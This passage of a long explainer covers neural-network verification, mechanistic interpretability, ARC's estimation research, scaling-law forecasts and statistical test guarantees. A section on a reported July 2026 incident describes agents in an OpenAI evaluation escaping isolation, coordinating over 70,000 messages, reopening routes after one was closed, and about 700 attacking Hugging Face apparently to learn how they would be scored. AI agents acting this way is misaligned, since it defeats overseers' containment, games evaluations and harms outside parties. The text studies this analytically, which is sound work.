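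The formula for R doesn't depend on the size of the network, so smoothing works for networks that are far too large for the other methods. But its guarantees weaken as the input grows. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 numbers as input, and changing each by 0.003 adds up to a distance of 1.16. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.003 is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. So when every pixel changes, a guarantee that covers a seemingly large distance may cover only invisible changes.

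### Testing Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines two theorems to argue that no checker for AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. The first is that a sound and complete checker cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness result if there is no fast method for NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The second is that a sound and tractable checker cannot be complete, because it has time for only finitely many queries.

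The second theorem fails on Agarwal's own example of systems with a hidden threshold θ. Under Agarwal's definition, a checker receives the system itself, so it can read θ. The proof wrongly assumes that two systems that give the same answers to the queries must get the same verdict, which is true only if the answers are all the checker receives.

This also undermines Agarwal's claim that the two obstacles are independent. Agarwal argues that the second would remain even if someone found a fast method for NP-complete problems. But a checker that reads the weights could use such a method to decide whether any given ReLU network obeys a given linear rule over a bounded region. Every ACAS Xu proof already covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite list of queries could do.

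Agarwal's experiment doesn't support the theorem, because it shows only that one verification method gives loose bounds. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square, then applied bound propagation to boxes of increasing size. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but gave no answer for boxes covering 64% or more. The 32 ReLUs correspond to 32 lines across the square, which divide it into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece. Checking the output at the corners of the pieces would therefore show almost immediately whether it stays at 0.5 or more throughout the square. It might not, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

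The trilemma still holds, because the first theorem is enough to establish it. No checker can be sound, complete and fast for all ReLU networks unless a fast method for NP-complete problems exists. The second theorem is still useful for people who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, such as outside auditors. If the owner agrees to deploy a smoothed version of the system, they can use randomised smoothing, which needs only queries but gives a statistical guarantee.

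### The barriers in "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* extends the hardness argument to systems that grow more capable. Its author assumes that more capable systems are more expressive, meaning that they can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on larger sets of inputs. He also assumes that a safe system must avoid catastrophe on every possible input, that more errors never mean less risk, and that society tolerates less risk as systems become more capable. He concludes that, as capability grows, the permitted error rate shrinks towards zero and verification becomes infeasible.

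Checking that a network is safe, meaning that no input breaks a rule, is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. The complementary question of whether some input does break a rule is NP-complete, so this result has the same limit as the one by Katz and colleagues, which is that it describes the worst case. Greater expressiveness makes the worst case worse, but a developer has to check only the network that came out of training. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGGNet16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, though these questions concerned small regions around particular images.

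The paper's definition of robust safety also permits no errors, although it appears to tolerate some. It calls a system robustly safe if, for every input, all nearby inputs lead to safe outputs. Every input counts as near itself, so this requires safe outputs on all inputs. The paper's other measure, the share of inputs with unsafe outputs, does allow errors, and testers can estimate it by sampling. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a billion is unsafe, they would need about three billion random tests without a failure. That number is large but not exponential, and the result would hold only for inputs from the same source as the tests.

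The stated premises also don't imply that the permitted error rate must approach zero. Suppose errors cause a catastrophe only if they affect more than 1% of inputs. Risk then never falls as errors increase, as the paper requires, but an error rate of 1% remains acceptable however little risk society tolerates. The conclusion needs the further premise that every error rate above zero carries some risk of catastrophe. That may well be true of very powerful systems, but it needs empirical evidence.

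The paper also argues, without relying on complexity, that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but that making the result safe would require examples only someone with the complete list could provide. ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the first claim, because its developers had the whole table of advice and used networks to save memory. The second claim is more plausible for a rule like "avoid harm" than for the ACAS Xu rules, which are constraints on five measured inputs and five scores. A verification tool can't check a rule until someone has written it in such a form.

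## Explaining a neural network whose every weight is visible

A verification tool can prove that a network's output stays below a limit without showing why. Similarly, someone can read every weight in the network's file without learning what procedure the network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure from the weights.

### Four meanings of transparency

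The word "transparent" can mean at least four things, and a network may be transparent in one sense and not in another.

| Meaning | What someone has | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the parts | Every weight, and every intermediate value in any run | Any idea of what the parts do |
| A correct account of the mechanism | A description of the procedure that matches what the network computes | A reader who can follow it |
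| An account a person can follow | A description simple enough to understand | Truth, since a simple story may be wrong |
| An account that predicts new behaviour | A way to tell what the network will do with untried inputs | Knowledge of the mechanism |

Suppose a network nearly always picks the largest of four numbers. Someone who knows only this can predict its output by picking the largest number themselves. This falls far short of full transparency, because they know nothing about how the network does it.

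Being able to see every weight in a network can be mistaken for being able to explain it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines networks that add numbers the way a clock does, so that 10 + 5 = 3 on a twelve-hour dial. It points out that earlier researchers described one part of such a network by running it on every possible input. Their description was as large as the part itself and explained little, and the method becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

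### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted settings. Unexplainability means that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decisions, no person could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. The two definitions nearly coincide, but he bases the first claim on the size of the explanation and the second on the limits of the reader. He exempts simple systems, such as programs that play tic-tac-toe.

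His main example is a network that approves or rejects mortgage applications based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and all the weights is just a copy of the network. One that names only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. There are eight sequences of three bits but only seven shorter sequences, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still allow each original to be recovered. The same holds for every length. He argues that if each decision is encoded in bits, together with the network and data behind it, some decisions have no complete explanation that is shorter than the encoding.

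The theorem shows that some sequences resist compression, but not that any trained network's decisions are among them. Training tends to produce regularities that a shorter description can use. A shorter explanation may also leave out only details that don't matter to the question. Suppose the mortgage system adds up points for the hundred facts and approves any total above zero. If income and savings contribute 13 points and the other facts together can subtract at most 10, those two facts guarantee approval, so they fully explain the decision, though not the exact score.

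If the other facts could subtract 15 points, the same explanation would be misleading, as Yampolskiy warns. Real networks don't just add up points, so showing that the omitted facts could not have changed the result may be as hard as verifying the aircraft networks was. Yampolskiy also considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that its decisions would be worse. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse they would be, which is an empirical question.

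Yampolskiy also describes an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct, and concludes from Gödel's theorem that some decisions have no such explanation. In his example, a chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. This proves that the sacrifice was right, but the program may have chosen it for some other reason. A complete record of a finite run always proves that the program produced its move, even if the move was bad. Every output of such a run therefore has a causal explanation, despite Gödel's theorem. Yampolskiy acknowledges that turning decisions into mathematical conjectures may not preserve what the decisions are about.

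His case for incomprehensibility rests mostly on analogies, such as an adult having to simplify an explanation for a small child. He also notes that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and that rewriting a network as a huge list of "if" statements would make it readable but not understandable. There could plausibly be accurate accounts that no one can understand. But people follow long arguments by writing them down and checking one piece at a time, so the limits of short-term memory don't determine how many accounts people can't understand.

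### Proofs about finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how good an explanation is. Their idea was that someone who understands a network should need less computation than someone who doesn't to prove how well it performs.

They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences. Four numbers was the longest sequence for which the team could feasibly check every case.

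The networks rely on attention, an operation that sets how much each item in a sequence contributes to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 5, 40, 12, 38, the number 40 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, and about 92% of the total. The networks then copy each number to the output in proportion to the attention it receives. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

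Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, the result never exceeds the network's actual accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of a proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They tried 102 proof strategies, including the following.

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved, on average |
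|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2^47, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Group the numbers and simplify two parts of the network | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Group the numbers and simplify one part, with a crude error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

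The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that is proved changes. Checking the simpler sequences reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the proved accuracy by another 25 points. A test on 10,000 random sequences would give a much better estimate than 70.2%, but it would have a small chance of being badly wrong, whereas the proof has none.

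### How understanding shortened the proofs

The first big reduction in computation comes from the network's structure. Its output is a weighted average of contributions from the four positions, plus a direct contribution from the last number. Roughly, a mixture of two smaller numbers can distort the output no more than the worse of them would alone. The proof can therefore cover the sequence 3, 9, 60, 20 by checking simpler sequences in which 3 or 9 appears without the other. It also assumes the least favourable order, which lowers the proved accuracy only a little because the networks almost ignore order. The proof counts a sequence as wrong if any of its simpler versions fails, so the proved accuracy is somewhat below the true accuracy.

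The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number in the sequence and a column for each possible number receiving attention. In the table's strongest pattern, the score rises with the number receiving attention and hardly depends on the last number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can therefore save more computation by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and checking only the worst case for the group.

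Bounding parts separately makes the total bound looser, for the same reason as in bound propagation. Suppose a score is the sum of y and z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0, but adding the minimum of each part gives 0 + (−10) = −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving an average from one part to the other. The average of z − y over both values of z is ½ − y. Moving this average to the first part turns y into ½ and leaves z − ½ in the second, so the separate minimums add up to 0, the true minimum. This method accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table. It works best when one part varies very little with one of its variables, and interpreting the network shows where this happens.

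The team also counted how many numbers each proof leaves to be filled in by observation. Running the model on every sequence leaves about 2^30, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence. The proof with simpler sequences leaves about 2^14, and the shortest proofs leave about 2^12 or 2^13. When the simplified attention pattern was closer to the model's actual pattern, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds, but even in the clearest case, this closeness explained only 41% of the variation.

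Proofs of this kind can also compare rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats a tight bound as evidence that an explanation is accurate, and a proof that takes little computation as evidence that it is simple. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the test to networks that learned a family of operations including clock addition. In one example, a new interpretation of a network led to a proof of 100% accuracy, while an older one led to a bound of 0%. The older interpretation could still be true, since the 0% bound shows only that it didn't support a proof. The new interpretation gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks, but not all.

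### What blocked larger networks

An interpretation never accounts for every weight exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. A proof has to allow for these small errors combining in the worst possible way. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that made the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

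*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to extend compact proofs to a language model. In the earlier work, people had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. The new method starts from a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to describe the activity in many layers as a combination of a few "features", which ideally correspond to concepts. A general procedure then turns the crosscoder into a proof. At each layer, the possible error is at most

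(Lipschitz bound of the layer) × (error so far) + (new error).

If every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 2 and adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 10.23. With current crosscoders, the method gives useful bounds for a single block of a layer but not for a whole model.

### How much the features account for

In the same paper, the researchers measured how well the features can stand in for the original activity by replacing it with the crosscoder's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. A fidelity of 1 means the model predicted as well as before, and 0 means it did no better than with the activity set to zero. For example, if the prediction error is normally 2, rises to 6 without the activity and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the fidelity is 0.9.

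In a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories, average fidelity was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. The features also overlapped heavily in their effects. In the second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Training the crosscoder to keep features separate raised this to 63%, but training for even more separation halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction.

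These figures are weak evidence of how much a person understands. High fidelity means the features preserve the information the model needs, but someone must still find out what each feature represents and how the features interact. Fidelity is also an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show whether the missing part includes a rare but dangerous behaviour.

An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, written when GPT-4 was current, reports that researchers had found tens of millions of features in much larger models such as Claude and GPT-4. It describes these features as a small fraction of the meaning in a large network. This count can't be converted into a percentage of a model's behaviour, because nobody knows how many features a model has in total or how much each one matters.

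### The matching sampling principle

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimates its main programme. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents them as a way around the difficulties of formal proof and includes one for the same network that finds the largest number.

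The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, that a "mechanistic" estimate, one based on the weights, can always do at least as well. The conjecture, as stated in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by an ARC researcher, is that for any network design and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling on average over random networks of that design.

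A more formal version appears in Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, which may be about as long as the weights themselves. If sampling would use N runs, the estimator may take about as long as N runs, and it must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output) / N,

where both sides are averages over randomly chosen questions about the network. The random questions close a loophole, because an explanation could otherwise just state the answer to a single question.

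ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule for mechanistic estimates is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 2^20 possible inputs, and a rough argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. If a hundred test runs all give 1, sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would still use 0 for the untested inputs, so its estimate would be 100/2^20, or about 0.0001. It may give 1 only if it is also given a structural reason why the output is always 1.

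This strictness is meant to help with rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew the three conditions, and knew they were independent, could estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million runs in total.

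ARC expects the structures in most networks to be too complex for a person to understand, so it wants an algorithm to read the explanation instead. If this works, people could get good estimates of a system's behaviour even if Yampolskiy is right about incomprehensibility. But an estimate is not a guarantee, because it may be wrong for a particular network even if the method is accurate on average.

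### Random networks and trained ones

The clearest results concern untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers like the ReLU networks in the previous section. Its method carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers, whereas bound propagation carries a range of values.

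The average output of a single ReLU is easy to calculate exactly. If the input z follows a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks their cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and variance, and the rest describe how a distribution differs from a normal one.

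Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, as long as the required error is small enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 units per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for four. For eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

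The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that much computation would usually find no such event. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

Trained networks are much harder because their weights are no longer independent random numbers. In early 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks as test cases. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the largest that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32, according to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, *AlgZoo*. Another network, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC writes in *AlgZoo* that matching sampling on this network would be "a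 major research breakthrough".

The networks of Gross and colleagues are about 19 times as large, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. Their task had a simple solution, and they accepted bounds much less accurate than a sampling estimate. The AIcrowd announcement of a contest to improve ARC's methods likewise starts with random networks and describes the trained case as "remarkably hard".

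### Whether a full account is a sensible aim

The essay in Hyperdimensional argues that regulators should not expect perfect explanations of neural networks. It quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suggested that most features may be so rare that nobody can find them. He called these a kind of "dark matter", but allowed that a breakthrough might change this. The essay also quotes Wolfram's view that machine learning succeeds because it isn't restricted to solutions people can understand. It expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable without a complete explanation.

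ARC's researchers believe the field spends too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much on partly understanding very large ones. The right choice depends partly on the purpose. An engineer who wants to repair a frequent fault needs to understand only the part of the network that causes it. Someone who wants to rule out a rare catastrophe can't ignore the unexplained parts, because any of them might contribute to it. The work on networks with a few hundred weights suggests that researchers are still very far from ruling out such catastrophes in large language models. ARC's executive director calls its programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

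Cryptographic results show that, under widely accepted assumptions, some hidden behaviours cannot feasibly be found by inspecting a finished network. ARC therefore plans to follow training and record structure as it enters the weights. According to a 2026 essay by an ARC researcher, the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such a record to improve an estimate.

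## Language models: what can be forecast as they grow

Nobody can yet explain a large language model from its weights, but developers can forecast some of its results before training it. They train several small models, measure how performance improves from one to the next, and extend the trend to a model that is too expensive to train more than once. These forecasts work well for average performance but are less reliable for particular abilities. People now describe AI systems as emergent in large part because of reports that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew.

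### What scaling laws forecast

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.25 gives about 1.39. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text left out of the training data.

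Some of this loss will always remain, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. The rest is the reducible loss, and it falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more computation for training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual formula, which in slightly different notation is

L = a · C^(−b).

L is the reducible loss, C is the amount of computation, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller models. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computation would cut the reducible loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much would cut it by about 29%. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) used a more detailed version that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

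total loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part that no model can remove.

People usually care less about loss than about whether a model gives the right answer. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a similar formula works for accuracy, Q:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

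These forecasts are good, but they are not guarantees. A scaling law summarises past results, and no theorem implies that the next model will follow it. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from their fit any model that scored less than five points above random guessing, because such low scores were too noisy. Their formula can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once it has begun to show, but it was not fitted to earlier stages.

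### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

In June 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. They gave each model a few worked examples of a task and then a new case to solve. *Emergence* (2025) reports that performance was random up to a certain scale and then rose well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation and specialised coding tasks among the examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict such abilities "by simply extrapolating" from smaller models, as quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025).

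Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Some scoring methods give credit only if the whole answer is correct. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then the accuracy per token raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that all 20 are correct |
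|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.82 |

Someone who compared only the first and last models in the final column would report that a new ability had appeared suddenly, although accuracy per token had improved gradually.

The strict score can still be the one that matters. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a user would experience a real jump. The gradual score provides a trend to extrapolate while the strict score is still close to zero, but small errors in that trend can cause large errors in the predicted strict score. If a forecaster predicts an accuracy per token of 0.95 and the true figure is 0.97, the chance of a perfect answer is 0.54 instead of the predicted 0.36.

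Changing the score doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Krajewski and colleagues mention that some abilities may instead appear once the loss falls below a threshold. If so, the jump is real, but a forecast of the loss might still help predict when it will happen.

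### Forecasts for particular tasks

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one project but not in another that offered fewer answer choices. Measuring the loss on a different text could reverse which training data seemed better.

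The 39% is the share of tasks that fitted one family of formulas, so it doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts will fail. Lourie and colleagues say their finding applies to current practice and that better methods may overcome the difficulties. The finding is compatible with the small errors that Krajewski and colleagues report, because Krajewski's team trained its own models with a consistent recipe and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks.

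All three researchers who wrote the critique then helped to develop one such method, which is the main subject of the paper by Hu and colleagues. They trained a neural network on the records of earlier training runs instead of choosing a formula. The network uses the first 20% of a new run to forecast the model's accuracy for the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, even though the formula was given the true future loss. The network also gave ranges that should have contained 80% of the results, and they contained 77.6%.

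Forecasting the rest of a training run is probably easier than forecasting a larger model that nobody has started to train, because the first part of the run already shows how that particular model learns.

Another problem is that models that fail every question on a hard test all get the same score. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid this by giving the model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model and measuring how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot yet find the solution itself may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. Patel and colleagues used these measurements to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a separate experiment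 that extrapolated to 18 times as much computation, the method had roughly half the error of existing methods.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast an upper limit on benchmark scores for each amount of training computation, set so that 98% of finished models would not exceed it. They estimated these limits from earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the limit was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, however, the limit kept rising as developers found better ways to train models.

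If 96% of models stay within the limit instead of 98%, the error is only two percentage points, but 4% of models exceed the limit, twice as many as expected.

### Forecasting when an ability appears

These methods forecast how well a model will do on a test. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead tried to forecast when during training a model would develop induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, a model with this ability will predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

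Earlier research had shown that induction depends on a simpler component, which attends to the previous token and forms first. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically about 975 steps after the simpler component passed a fixed threshold. Watching the training loss instead would have given only about 50 steps of warning.

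Howe turned this into a rule that induction will appear 975 steps after the alarm, plus or minus 150. He used 15 of the runs to set the width of this interval, and the forecast was right for all of the other 15. He then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. It was right for 10 out of 10 with a wider model and sparser repetition in the text, and for 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

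He also looked for ways to make the rule fail. In one language, the simpler component was useful for another purpose, and he prevented ten models from learning induction. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring both the component and an early sign of induction in the model's output removed these false alarms.

The evidence comes from one researcher's preprint about tiny models and an ability whose mechanism was already known. It doesn't show that anyone can make such a forecast for a frontier model. But Howe could forecast an ability that appeared abruptly and that nobody had programmed, so an ability can be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense and still be possible to foresee.

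### The claim that new abilities cannot be foreseen

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that no human or AI can monitor an advanced AI system well enough to predict all its capabilities before they appear. He defines monitorability as the ability to accurately predict a system's potential advanced capabilities for any input. Some of his reasons, such as computational irreducibility, are general arguments about complex systems, while others are specific to new abilities.

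He writes that emergent properties "by definition" cannot be detected in advance, because they arise from interactions that nobody encoded in the design. This doesn't follow, since nobody encoded induction in Howe's models either. Defining an emergent ability as one that nobody can foresee would make the claim true, but we would still have to find out which abilities are emergent.

Yampolskiy has a better argument about abilities that nobody tests for. He considers the objection that smaller models already have early forms of the new abilities, and replies that these don't help predict an ability nobody has thought to measure. He quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who point out that developers may not know about a capability until someone happens to enter a request that elicits it. Further training after release can add more capabilities.

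The forecasts described above don't refute this argument, because each starts with a test that someone has already written. The network of Hu and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for tasks left out of its training, but people still had to supply those tasks and the language model's early scores on them. Such forecasts can't show that the list of tasks is complete.

Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict specific capabilities, and his abstract claims only that they cannot reliably foresee "some" of them. The evidence is consistent with this narrower claim but doesn't prove it. Some guarantees also don't require a complete list of capabilities, as the earlier example of an agent with no means of reaching the safe showed. Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the restriction it depends on.

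### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

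METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents had worked together on large projects and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation would score them. This is emergent behaviour in the ordinary sense. A scaling law for one model's test scores doesn't cover what a thousand copies will do together.

The incident shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed and that the agents were not isolated, although any guarantee about separate agents would have assumed they were. The behaviour may still have been foreseeable. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that agents had started leaving notes for one another during training in May. Noticing these notes would have given someone a warning, much like the early component in Howe's models, although it might not have shown how large the later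 effort would be. A warning would not have been enough without a better remedy, because when OpenAI closed one route in early July, agents found another within days.

One failure, however serious, can't prove that prediction is impossible, because it is evidence only about the methods in use, and an impossibility claim has to cover every method, including those nobody has tried. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, that "under current systems" AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their test environments.

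### What a clean test record supports

Even if we can't foresee every behaviour, we can run a system many times and count its failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p after n tests without a failure, we set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

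This statistical guarantee requires no knowledge of how the system works, so it applies equally to a thermostat and a language model. But the bound falls slowly, and a low failure rate can still mean many failures. At 0.1%, a system that handles a million requests a day could fail on a thousand of them.

The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 100 questions and rephrase each one 30 times, they may learn little more from the 3,000 results than from the original 100, for which the bound is 3%. Agents that exchange information, as they did in July, don't provide independent results. And if developers repair a failure and repeat the same tests, they can't count the new results as fresh evidence, because they have adapted the system to those tests.

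### Conformal prediction

The 3/n bound applies to outcomes that are either a success or a failure. Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for a numerical forecast by turning it into an interval. Howe used a version of this method for his training runs.

The method starts with any forecasting rule and n past cases that played no part in developing it. For each case, we calculate the error, which is the distance between the forecast and the actual result, and we then sort the errors from smallest to largest. Let ε be the share of misses that we are willing to accept, and let q be the error in position

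k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The interval for a new case extends from its forecast minus q to its forecast plus q. The guarantee is

P(the new result lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

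With 15 past cases and ε = 0.1, as in Howe's experiment, k is 15, so q is the largest of the 15 errors. The guaranteed coverage is 15/16, or about 94%. For a 99.9% interval, we would need at least 999 past cases, because with fewer, k would exceed the number of cases.

The guarantee holds even if the forecasting rule is poor, but a poor rule has large errors and so gives a wide interval, which may be as uninformative as the ball around Lorenz's paths. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. An interval that always contains the result for the easy 80% of cases, and contains it half the time for the hard 20%, has 90% coverage overall, a figure that would badly mislead someone who cares only about the hard cases.

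### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n bound and conformal prediction both assume that later cases resemble the tested ones. The bound assumes that cases are drawn independently from one source. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

A change of users can make this assumption false. Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 tests based on ordinary customers' questions, and a new group later asks 5% of the questions it receives. If the chatbot fails on 10% of the new group's questions, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% bound. An attacker can raise the rate further by searching for a question that causes a failure and asking it repeatedly.

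New tasks and new methods of training cause similar problems. Later models exceeded the limits that Zhang and colleagues estimated for mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that the formula-based forecasts had about four times as much error on unfamiliar models, which differed in training data, size and architecture. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, the gap between the alarm and the ability became 2.27 times as long. It was then roughly 2,200 steps, far above 1,125, the upper end of his original interval.

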